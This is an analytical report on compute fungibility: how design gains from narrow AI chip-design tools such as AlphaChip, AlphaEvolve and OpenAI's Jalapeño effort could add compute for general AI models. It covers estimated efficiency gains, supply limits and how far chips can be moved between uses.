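# Compute fungibility: how gains from narrow chip-design tools can reach general AI

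## What is the argument from better chips to more capable general AI?

Compute fungibility is the degree to which computing power obtained for one purpose can serve another. To develop AI safely, some people want to build powerful systems that each work in a single domain. They hope to get much of the benefit of AI without the dangers of a system that can work in any domain. Software that only designs computer chips seems to fit this plan. But better chips provide more computing power, and whoever owns that power can use it for any kind of AI, including the general kind that the plan's supporters hoped to avoid.

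### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" means computing power. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s) and the total compute used in a training run in FLOP.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but compute is physical, so nobody else can use a chip while one company is using it.

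A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's score on its task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of that time took about 10^25 to 10^26 operations (FLOP). If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest, that many calculations would take around a billion years.

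Faster chips let a developer do more computation in the same time without adding chips. A single chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under twelve days. If each chip were 10% faster, the same ten thousand would perform 1.1 × 10^25 operations in that time.

Inference means running a finished model, as when someone types a question and the model produces an answer. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but popular services produce so many that, as Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024, most AI compute already went to inference. Inference compute used to matter mainly for how many people a model could serve. It now also affects how well the model performs, because developers have trained models to work through a problem in many steps before answering, and taking more steps often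 gives better answers. Extra compute can therefore improve a model's performance both during training and during use.

### Narrow tools and general models

Aguirre defines narrow AI as a system trained for one task or a small family of tasks, which needs retraining before it can do anything else. A general-purpose system can perform a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it for. He cares most about how the two differ in predictability. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. The people who build a general model may be surprised even by which tasks it can do.

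The case for narrow AI as a safer course rests on Aguirre's view that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of the three, though he accepts that such tools can still hurt people. In the essay's online edition, Keep The Future Human, he compares a tool to a chainsaw and the alternative to a pet tiger.

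The line between narrow and general AI is not always clear. Aguirre classifies AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structure, as narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks within biology. In chip design, Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, describe engineers using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at nearly every stage of the work. A tool built on such a model may have abilities broader than its job. The argument below concerns tools that can only design chips, because that is where narrowness should offer the most protection.

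### How a chip gets made

Chip design starts with requirements for what the chip must do, how fast it must do it, and how much power and area it can use. Architects turn these into a structure of components. Engineers then write a logic description, which is code specifying how data moves through the circuit from one clock cycle to the next. Software converts this code into a network of logic gates. Engineers then use other software to work out the physical layout, which is where each block sits on the silicon and how the wires run between blocks.

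Verification, the search for errors, continues throughout the design process. A mistake that survives into manufacturing can force the company to revise the design and make the chip again, which is expensive and takes months, so firms spend heavily on finding mistakes early. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes 60 to 70 per cent of development cost and schedule. They also cite a 2024 industry study in which even design engineers spent about half their time on verification. A tool that helped only with verification might therefore save a lot of time without making the finished chip any faster.

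Once the layout passes its final checks, the company sends it out for fabrication, packaging and testing. Engineers call this tape-out, according to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting a design's quality from its code. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the next steps. The factory makes masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon, over hundreds of steps. Another plant usually cuts the disc into separate chips, tests them and packages the good ones. For AI chips, packaging includes joining the processor to stacks of very fast memory. The packaged chips go into servers, the servers into racks, and the racks into a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

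Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS, which reports gaps of 27, 15 and 15 months between the deployments of the first four generations of Google's own AI chip, the TPU. Manufacturing follows, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before.

A design tool is used before tape-out. It can make a chip faster or smaller, reduce its power use, or get it to tape-out sooner. This report calls any of these improvements a "design gain". Design tools do not build factories, make memory or generate electricity.

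### Why chip design is the hard case

A chip-design tool produces something that every other AI system uses, whereas very little depends on a chess program's moves. If any narrow tool has effects beyond its own task, a chip-design tool should be the first. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) lists the design of circuits for graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, among the ways narrow AI was improving the inputs to other AI. Google and OpenAI have since used AI in designing their own chips.

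The failure would happen through fungibility, an economic term whose standard example is money. A parent gives a student 800 a month strictly for rent, and the student spends all of it on rent. The student would otherwise have paid the rent from wages, so 800 of those wages is now free for holidays or textbooks. The student has met the parent's condition, but it has very little effect on what the student can buy.

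Compute can move between uses in the same two ways. Its owner can switch it to a different use, such as running a language model this week on the chips that ran a weather forecast last week. Or new compute can take over one job and free other compute for different work. If a company buys chips that can only run video recommendations, the more flexible chips that used to run them become available for other work. This indirect route is called displacement, as in the example of the student's wages.

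Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of how AI might speed up its own development, states that better research and design yields chips with higher FLOP/s from the same number of factories, and that AI trained or run on those chips becomes more capable. Forethought is describing the automation of all the intellectual work at chip designers, chip manufacturers and the firms that equip them, which is far more than one narrow design tool would do. The same reasoning applies to a narrow tool, but the effect would be smaller.

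Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a precedent for looking beyond any single tool. It describes a future of many separate AI services, including one that develops new services. Drexler proposed this as an alternative to the idea of one opaque machine improving itself, but in his account the collection as a whole still has general intelligence, which a person inspecting the services one at a time would not find in any of them.

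### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The narrow tool improves the design of chips.
2. Better designs yield more usable compute, meaning compute that actually runs in data centres.
3. The owners of that compute can spend it on general models.
4. General models become more capable when they get more compute.
5. The people who hold the compute will in fact spend it that way.

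Therefore the narrowness of the tool does not bound what the whole system of tools, chips and developers can do.

Premise 1 is a causal claim about engineering. It requires that the chip be better than the one engineers would have designed without the tool. Showing that AI was used in the design process does not establish this.

Premise 2 depends on factories and power stations as well as chip design. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares two flagship chips from Nvidia, the largest chip designer. The H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Better designs contributed to that gain, but so did smaller transistors and a switch to less precise arithmetic, so a design tool could account for only part of it. IAPS cites an analysis that attributes about 27 per cent of the growth in training compute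 to better chips, 40 per cent to using more of them and 33 per cent to longer training runs. Chip production also depends on the supply of memory, which was perhaps its tightest limit in late 2025, and Epoch AI points out that chips that cannot get electricity sit in warehouses.

Premise 3 is a claim about possibility, because it uses the word "can". Graphics processors are the best-known case. Engineers developed them to draw images, and around 2010 to 2012 researchers found that they were also very good for training neural networks. Other chips may be much harder to redirect, and for those the argument has to rely on displacement.

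Premise 4 is based on a pattern that researchers have observed over years of building larger models. According to Aguirre, more training compute reliably improves certain well-defined scores for a given type of model, but its link to general abilities is looser. A larger training run will almost certainly produce new and better abilities, but it is hard to predict which ones.

Premise 5 concerns people and firms, and without it the first four premises establish only an opportunity. Demand for compute is strong. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that Google's chief executive called the company "supply constrained", and finds that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, though chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. But an estimate listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20 to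 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. The rest did not necessarily go to narrow uses, since the estimate leaves out Google, which also builds general models, but the figure does mean that we cannot assume where an extra chip will go.

Some of the gain can be lost at each step of the argument. Let *d* be the fraction by which the tool's designs raise the speed of new chips, *u* the fraction of that increase left after the limits of power and memory, and *f* the fraction of the remaining compute that goes to general models, displacement included. The extra compute for general models is then about *d* × *u* × *f* of what the chips would have supplied anyway. With invented values of 10, 50 and 40 per cent, this comes to 2 per cent. The argument fails if any factor is zero. If all three are small but positive, the conclusion holds as worded, but the effect may be too small to matter.

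It therefore helps to separate two versions of the argument. In the strong version, narrowness gives no protection, so a world that builds only chip-design tools is as exposed to dangerous general AI as one that builds general models directly. For this to hold, all five premises must be true, very little of the gain can be lost along the chain, and narrowness must not protect against anything else, such as misbehaviour by the tool itself.

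The weak version of the argument is that narrowness gives less protection than it seems to. It requires only that some of the gain from better chips reach general AI. Someone who holds this view can still think that a chip-design tool is much safer to build than a general model, but they deny that a system's effects must be limited to chips because designing chips is all it can do.

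## How much extra compute do AI chip-design tools yield?

AI tools have improved parts of several real chips, often reducing the part's area by about 10 per cent. This supports the first premise of the argument, at least for those parts. The second premise concerns compute in data centres, where a gain of this size comes to about 1 per cent on plausible assumptions, because each part is only a fraction of its chip and new chips are only a fraction of those an owner has installed. Tools that finish a design sooner may yield a larger gain, but only for some months.

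Most of the public evidence comes from three projects: Google's AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve, and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. Only AlphaChip is a narrow tool. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini language models, and OpenAI used its own general models to help design Jalapeño. Those two projects help us estimate the value of a better design, but they are poor evidence of what a narrow tool could achieve.

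### AlphaChip

A processor contains many large blocks, such as memory banks, and many thin wires connecting them. Engineers decide where each block goes, a step they call floorplanning. Long wires slow signals down and use more power, and each region of the chip has room for only so many wires. Google researchers released an AI method for floorplanning in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in 2021. Google later named it AlphaChip.

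Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that AlphaChip treats the task as a kind of game. It starts with an empty grid and places one component at a time. Once every component is in place, a program scores the layout, and training adjusts AlphaChip's parameters to make high-scoring layouts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which Google had already used for its Go-playing programs. In the 2021 paper, the score combined an estimate of total wire length with penalties for crowded wiring and for packing components too tightly. The researchers used these estimates because calculating a layout's true speed and power use with ordinary design software takes far too long to repeat for every attempt.

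Before using AlphaChip on a new generation of Google's TPU, engineers train it on blocks from earlier generations. It represents a circuit as a network of connected components, so what it learns on one block can help it with another.

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaChip produces a chip layout in hours, while engineers need weeks or months. Google used its layouts in three successive TPU generations and gave it more of the floorplan each time. Google also used it for a general-purpose data-centre processor, and the chip designer MediaTek extended the method for its own products. Google compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of its own physical design team and found that AlphaChip's had shorter wires on average in all three generations. Google did not say how much the shorter wires improved the speed or power use of the finished TPUs. Shorter wires should help with both, but a chip's slowest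 path limits its speed, so the percentage gain in speed may be much smaller than the percentage cut in average wire length.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's baselines

How much a tool gains depends on what we compare it with. The 2021 paper reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to make layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in power, performance and area. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt parts of the method that Google's public code left out, ran it on publicly available circuits, and compared it with other ways of placing blocks, including a commercial tool and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that tries random changes and keeps those that improve the layout, along with some that make it worse, accepting fewer of the bad ones as the search goes on. The older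 methods generally did better than AlphaChip.

In *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, concluded from two separate evaluations that Google's method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team had not run the method as published. The team had skipped pre-training on earlier chip blocks, used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many GPUs, and stopped training before it converged. The Google researchers also thought the test circuits were unlike modern chips.

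I think the missing practice is the most serious of these objections, because AlphaChip's main advantage over simulated annealing is that it learns from earlier designs, while simulated annealing starts from scratch each time. But Google only released a pre-trained version in 2024, so Cheng's team could not have tested it. Both sides could be right about their own experiments, since AlphaChip may beat Google's engineers after practicing on Google's designs even if it loses to older methods on public circuits without practice.

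Google's decision to manufacture these layouts is good evidence that they work well, since a poor layout in a mass-produced chip would be an expensive mistake. But Premise 1 requires comparing the chip Google made with the one it would have made using the best conventional tools, and nobody outside Google can do that. I guess that AlphaChip improves a finished chip's performance by somewhere between nothing and a few per cent. The claim that it saves weeks of floorplanning is more believable, though it may not bring tape-out forward by as much, because verification takes up most of the schedule.

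### AlphaEvolve's circuit

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to code. Automatic tests score each new program, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. The method requires tasks whose results a computer can check, such as circuit design.

AlphaEvolve improved a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve rewrote its code to remove unnecessary bits. The new version passed checks for correctness, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the circuit was in the silicon of the next TPU generation and that engineers regularly used AlphaEvolve in designing TPUs.

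Google gave no figure in either announcement for the power, area or time that the new circuit saves. The figures usually quoted for AlphaEvolve come from its work on software. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute. It also made one of Gemini's kernels (small programs that each run one operation on the chip) 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

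The drop from 23 per cent to 1 per cent implies that the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time. Improving one circuit likewise has a much smaller effect on the whole chip, because the rest of the chip is unchanged. The 0.7 per cent figure is a more useful benchmark, since Google measured it across its entire fleet. That gain required only a software change and applied to old and new chips alike.

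### How long Jalapeño took to design

OpenAI designed Jalapeño, its first chip, for inference and built it with Broadcom, which helps customers turn their designs into chips. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, it said that going from initial design to tape-out took nine months, and that this was probably the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip.

The year and a half or two years that a chip usually takes covers more of the work than these nine months do, so the two are not directly comparable. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from the industry conference where OpenAI's engineers presented the chip, counts the nine months from the first logic description, when the team had already spent some months on the architecture. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), written for the semiconductor research firm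 SemiAnalysis, counts from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and gives about 16 months to tape-out in November 2025. Those 16 months are best compared with the Tom's Hardware estimate that designing a chip of this sort from scratch typically takes 18 to 24 months.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* about the economics of AI chips, gives another typical figure, about 18 months from the logic description to bring-up, when engineers get the first manufactured chips working. For Jalapeño, that period began around February 2025. Accounts differ on when it ended. ServeTheHome reports that software was running on the chip in early 2026, while Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the team had worked with manufactured chips for only three months.

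| Period | Jalapeño | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Start of project to tape-out | about 16 months | 18 to 24 months |
| Logic description to tape-out | about 9 months | no comparable figure |
| Logic description to first working chips | about 12 to 15 months | about 18 months |

OpenAI saved a few months by either comparison, perhaps as many as eight. AI explains only part of the saving. OpenAI attributed the speed to close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses a lot of logic from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues see the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very good team.

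The team may also have used some of the time it saved to improve the chip. According to ServeTheHome, engineers made major changes until the day they froze the logic description. A tool that shortens each round of design and testing lets a team finish early or fit in more rounds, and we can't tell from the schedule alone how much any extra rounds improved the chip.

### What AI changed inside the chip

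OpenAI published more detail in November 2026, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the results in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI had used its models on Jalapeño since early 2025, beginning with GPT-4o. One change to a multiplier reduced its area by about 15 per cent and let it finish in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that AI-proposed changes cut the circuit area of the chip's matrix unit by about 10 per cent and that of its vector unit by about 13 per cent. At the August conference, it had put the vector unit's reduction at 8 per cent. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

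These gains also shrink between a single circuit and a larger unit. ServeTheHome lists a 56 per cent improvement over a human baseline for one type of multiplication, but a matrix unit was only 10 per cent smaller. The whole chip gains even less because it also needs memory connections, networking and control logic. If, for illustration, the matrix and vector units together covered half the chip, making both 10 per cent smaller would free 5 per cent of the chip's area. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team used the savings to fit more computing performance into the chip.

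OpenAI also worked with the chip designer AMD on blocks that AMD's engineers had already optimised. 凤凰网 reports improvements of up to 14 per cent in a combined measure of power, performance and area for important blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor, and of less than 10 per cent for blocks of its next main processor. OpenAI said the work on the graphics processor took under five months and would usually take about a year. AMD has since sent designs with some of the changes for manufacture. I find this stronger evidence for premise 1 than Jalapeño, because an established company's mature design is harder to improve than the first draft of a new chip. However, 14 per cent was the best result, and we don't know the average.

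### Jalapeño's efficiency

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on a public benchmark called InferenceX, using three language models. It divided the number of tokens (short pieces of words) each system processed by the rated power of its chips.

| Language model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Nvidia, tokens per second per kW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 |
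| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 |

These are peak figures. At very fast response speeds, where Nvidia's systems process little text per kilowatt, Jalapeño's lead was much larger. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. They point out that the benchmark uses single requests of a fixed size, which are easier to tune for than the long exchanges of an AI agent. They also consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, because it uses the same generation of memory and reached tape-out only a month before Jalapeño.

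Jalapeño can do 13.4 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 × 10^15 per kilowatt. Nvidia's previous-generation chip, Blackwell Ultra, can do 15 × 10^15 at 1,400 watts, or about 11 × 10^15 per kilowatt, based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) and the power rating OpenAI used. A Rubin processor can do 15 to 19 × 10^15 per kilowatt, depending on its power setting, based on figures from Shan and colleagues. On paper, then, most of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell Ultra disappears when it is compared with Rubin, which is from its own generation. In practice, Jalapeño still processed more text per megawatt than Rubin had in Nvidia's July results, and about the same amount per dollar.

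OpenAI attributes the chip's performance to designing the processor, memory, network and software together, so that data travels less. Newer memory, smaller transistors and the omission of features needed only for training also help. AI's contribution to the circuits was the roughly 10 per cent of area in certain units, and neither the 1.5 nor the 1.9 figure measures how much that added.

### From a better circuit to usable compute

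To see what a gain of this size is worth, imagine a data centre that already uses all the electricity it can get. An AI tool redesigns one block of the next chip to do the same work with 10 per cent less power. The numbers in this example are invented.

The block uses 30 per cent of the chip's power, so the whole chip uses 3 per cent less. Chips draw 70 per cent of the site's power, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment, so a site full of new chips would save 2.1 per cent. But new chips make up only 40 per cent of the fleet, measured by power, and the older ones stay as they are. The site as a whole therefore saves

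0.10 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.0084,

or about 0.8 per cent of its power. If the owner buys enough additional chips to use it, the site gets about 0.8 per cent more compute. This is the *d* × *u* of the first section, before we ask how much of the compute goes to general models.

| Power saved in the redesigned blocks | Blocks' share of chip power | Chips' share of site power | New chips' share of fleet | Extra compute |
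|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 100% | 2.1% |
| 14% | 60% | 70% | 100% | 6.2% |

The last row uses deliberately generous assumptions: AMD's best result is purely a power saving, it applies to more than half of the chip, and the owner has replaced every old chip. Even so, the site gets only about 6 per cent more compute.

Chips may also draw less than the assumed 70 per cent of a site's power. Shan and colleagues describe a Jalapeño system of 128 chips that draws about 160 kilowatts, including the computers that manage it. At 700 watts each, the chips account for about 90 kilowatts, or 56 per cent, and counting any cooling outside the racks would lower that share further. Using 56 per cent instead of 70 reduces the first result to about 0.7 per cent.

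In this example data centre, the redesigned block would provide about as much extra compute as AlphaEvolve recovered with its scheduling rule, a single software change, but would take years longer.

A much better chip would yield a larger gain. If new chips did 1.5 times as much work per watt as the old ones and again drew 40 per cent of the site's power, the site would get 20 per cent more compute. So far, people have achieved gains of that size by rethinking a whole chip, with AI helping on the details. *Defying Moore* suggests that more such gains are possible. In its simulations, a specialised design made with older 12-nanometre manufacturing outperformed two leading Nvidia chips made with newer 7- and 5-nanometre processes. An AI tool that could invent better architectures might therefore yield far more compute than one that trims circuits. AlphaChip cannot invent architectures, because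 it only decides where to place a finished list of blocks.

### The value of arriving early

A design tool can also get the same chip finished sooner. Suppose the best available chips improve by 40 per cent a year. In nine months they improve by a factor of 1.4^0.75, or about 1.29. A company that gets its new chip nine months early therefore has chips about 29 per cent better than it would otherwise have had during those months.

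The 40 per cent annual growth rate is an assumption. The two Nvidia chips that Epoch AI compared imply growth of about 60 per cent a year in computation per dollar, though not all of that came from better design. Saving nine months is also more than the evidence supports. At 40 per cent a year, the benefit is about 9 per cent if AI saves three months and about 18 per cent if it saves six.

These percentages are large compared with 0.8, but they apply only to the new chips. If early chips are a tenth of the fleet, a 29 per cent advantage raises total compute by about 3 per cent. The advantage also ends after nine months, when the chip would have been ready anyway, unless the next generation comes early too. By contrast, a more efficient circuit saves power for as long as the chip is in use. How far extra compute puts a company ahead of its rivals depends on how much general models improve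 with it.

### Which limits absorb a gain

Much of a gain in arithmetic speed can be lost while the processor waits for data from memory. *Defying Moore* models this by dividing a program's running time according to what holds it back. In simplified form,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*),

where *c* is the share of the time limited by arithmetic and *s* is how many times faster the arithmetic becomes. The model's value of *c* for language models is 0.64. If a tool makes the arithmetic 10 per cent faster, *s* is 1.1 and the program runs about 6 per cent faster. When a language model writes an answer one token at a time, memory limits it much more. If *c* were 0.1, the same tool would make the program less than 1 per cent faster.

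The same limit applies to larger gains. In the article's model, moving from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster but language models only 2.9 times faster, because the memory still delivers data at the same rate.

Other limits restrict how many chips a company can get or run, and then the value of a design gain depends on which resource is scarce:

- If factories cannot process enough silicon, a smaller circuit helps, because each disc yields more chips or each chip holds more computing units.
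- If memory or packaging is scarce, smaller processors do not help much, since each still needs its own stacks of memory and its place on a packaging line. A processor that gets more work out of the same memory does help.
- If electricity is scarce, the useful gain is a reduction in the energy used per operation.

Memory may have been the tightest limit in late 2025, but by August 2026 Shan and colleagues saw electricity as the main constraint on OpenAI, ahead of money and floor space. Nvidia said at the same conference that power was limiting data centres. Companies can install processors faster than utilities can upgrade the grid, so some operators now generate electricity on site with gas turbines. Saving power is therefore unusually valuable at present, which is why the example above holds power fixed.

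A limit on power can also hide limits on memory and packaging. OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts, which would power about 80,000 chips at 160 kilowatts per 128 chips, without allowing for extra cooling. Each chip carries 216 gigabytes of the newest high-speed memory, or about 17 million gigabytes in total. Better circuit design can reduce the power those chips use, but OpenAI would still have to buy the memory and find space on a packaging line for every chip.

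### From tape-out to an installed fleet

Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI still had only engineering samples, and a revised version, with about 25 per cent better performance per watt, was being manufactured. OpenAI expects to deploy the first systems by the end of 2026, though Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that their number will be limited. Production will increase gradually during 2027, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output towards the end of that year.

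For OpenAI's chip, that makes about 13 months from tape-out to the first deployments and about two years to deployment in large numbers. Nvidia's Rubin went through packaging tape-out in October 2025 and was starting to reach customers about ten months later, in August 2026. Nvidia, with its established products and suppliers, is getting from tape-out to customers faster than OpenAI, though OpenAI may have designed its chip unusually quickly.

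Google had already accepted AlphaEvolve's circuit for an upcoming TPU in May 2025, but a year later it still described the chip as next-generation. Even after a new chip starts shipping, its share of the fleet grows only as fast as factories can deliver it and owners can find power for it. When a design tool finishes its work, the 40 per cent share in the example could therefore still be years away.

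These delays matter less if a company releases improved chips regularly, because gains from earlier designs keep arriving while engineers work on later ones. But the delays limit how much a faster design tool can shorten the wait for a new chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño will have taken about 40 months from the first hires to the bulk of its production, including 16 months before tape-out. If AI had halved those 16 months, the total would still have been about 32.

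## Can compute built for one use be spent on another?

Most AI chips in today's data centres can run almost any neural network, so their owners can move them from a narrow task to a general model by changing the software. Newer chips are more specialised, and some can only run finished models. This weakens premise 3 less than one might expect, because most of the new chips specialise in running large language models, which are already general, and a chip that can do only one job frees any more flexible chips that were doing that job before.

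### Why one cluster can do many jobs

Neural networks rely on multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, whether the numbers stand for words, the amino acids in a protein or the videos a person has watched. A model's parameters are stored in the chip's memory as data, so the owner can turn a protein-folding cluster into a chatbot cluster by copying different parameters into memory and starting a different program. To train a model, the owner runs a program that also adjusts the parameters.

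*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) says Google originally designed TPUs for its own needs, such as voice recognition and translation. Google now trains and runs Gemini on them and supplies them to nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes a securities firm that uses TPUs for financial research, a company that trains self-driving software on them and another that trains video generators. When a customer stops renting TPUs, Google can use them for Gemini.

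Chips can prove useful for purposes their designers did not foresee, as the history of graphics processors shows. Hooker (2020) recalls in *The Hardware Lottery* that in 2012 a Google team needed 16,000 cores of ordinary processors (CPUs) to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics processors. A narrow tool that improved graphics chips in 2005 would also have improved the hardware for general AI, probably without anyone involved knowing.

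Compute built for one use does not always transfer well to another. In the 1980s, engineers built computers specialized for the AI of the time, which mainly applied logical rules. Hooker explains that most of these machines were poor at running neural networks, so even a large stock of them would have been little use to the researchers who built today's AI. A chip transfers easily only between uses that rely on the same kind of arithmetic. Language models use the same kind as most other current neural networks.

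### What a switch costs

Google's latest chips give some idea of what it costs to switch. In April 2026 the company announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give these specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | large-scale training | inference and reasoning |
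| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers, operations per second | 12.6 × 10^15 | 10.1 × 10^15 |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of main memory | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Memory on the processor itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in the largest closely linked group | 9,600 | 1,024 |

Switching a chip to a new use can be hard because its circuits handle only numbers of particular lengths. Shorter numbers allow more operations per second but are less precise. Physics simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while the 8t reaches its top speed with 4-bit numbers. Training generally needs longer numbers than inference, because each step changes a parameter by a tiny amount that rounding could erase. A chip that handles only very short numbers might therefore run a model well but be unable to train it.

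Training and running a model also place different demands on memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip reads the parameters again for each new token, so it needs fast memory. The 8i's memory is about 1.3 times as fast as the 8t's. During training, the chips must also store intermediate results and a record of recent adjustments, which takes up several times as much space as the parameters. A large training run therefore spreads its data over thousands of chips.

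Those chips have to exchange results at every step, so the links between them matter too. The 8t's links form a grid, which works well when each chip communicates mostly with its neighbours. The 8i's links form a more compact network, in which a message between any two of 1,024 chips crosses at most 7 links, compared with 16 in a grid of that size. This makes answers faster but keeps the groups small. Google would need about twelve groups of 8i chips to match the peak speed of one full group of 8t chips in a training run, and would have to join them over a slower network.

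Software can also make it hard to switch chips. Programmers often tune their code so closely to one type of chip that it runs much less efficiently on others, as Hooker notes. This is now a minor problem within Google's line of chips, since the same code runs on the seventh and eighth generations and a compiler adapts it to their different wiring. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's takes more work, though AI systems that write and tune kernels, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, should reduce that work.

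Despite these differences, Google can use either chip for the other's work. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can run various workloads, and an 8i has 80 per cent of an 8t's peak speed. In the largest training runs, the slower connections between groups of chips would reduce performance much more than the missing 20 per cent, but a smaller run could fit inside one group. Switching these two chips between uses therefore loses some compute, but the owner will still do it if the second use is valuable enough.

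### Why chips are becoming more specialised

For decades, specialised chips were usually a bad investment, because a company could get most of the benefit by waiting for the next general-purpose processor. If ordinary processors become 50 per cent faster every year, a specialised chip that starts out twice as fast keeps its lead for only about 1.7 years. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and 30 to 80 million dollars to develop, so the lead might disappear before the company recovered its investment. If ordinary processors improve by only 8 per cent a year, the same lead lasts nine years.

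Progress in general-purpose processors slowed, and large users began to order custom chips. This shift can reinforce itself. Sales of general-purpose processors pay for the next generation, so each big user that leaves reduces the money available to improve them. The remaining users see slower progress, which gives more of them a reason to leave. Eventually computing may split into separate branches, where a better chip in one does little for the others.

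This is a strong objection to treating all compute as a single pool. A better circuit for multiplying matrices hardly helps a database, because it spends much of its time fetching scattered records. But premise 3 requires only that compute can be used for general models, and those models belong to the branch of computing that attracts the most investment. The users who lose from the split are those with unusual or small-scale needs.

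Hooker raises a different doubt, about whether future general models will use the same arithmetic as present ones. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Capsule networks, image-recognition models intended to cope better with objects seen from different angles, lost this lottery. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on graphics processors and TPUs.

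If the next big advance in general AI depends on operations like these, today's chips will be much less useful for it than you would expect from their speed. Hooker thought in 2020 that this might well happen. But general models have since become far more capable while still relying mainly on matrix multiplication. The lottery helps explain this, since researchers tend to pursue ideas that run well on the chips they have. A developer can also search for methods that suit its existing chips. It may miss better methods that way, but its chips stay useful for general models.

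### Specialised chips for general models

In November 2026 Google added two chips to the eighth generation of TPUs, bringing the year's total to four. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, reports that the TPU 8i Max has twice the compute and memory of the 8i, for models that work through very long documents or conversations. The TPU 8tx protects confidential data while a model is processing it. The chips' uses still overlap, since the 8tx is an inference chip with the same architecture as the 8t, and Google Cloud also recommends it for small-scale training.

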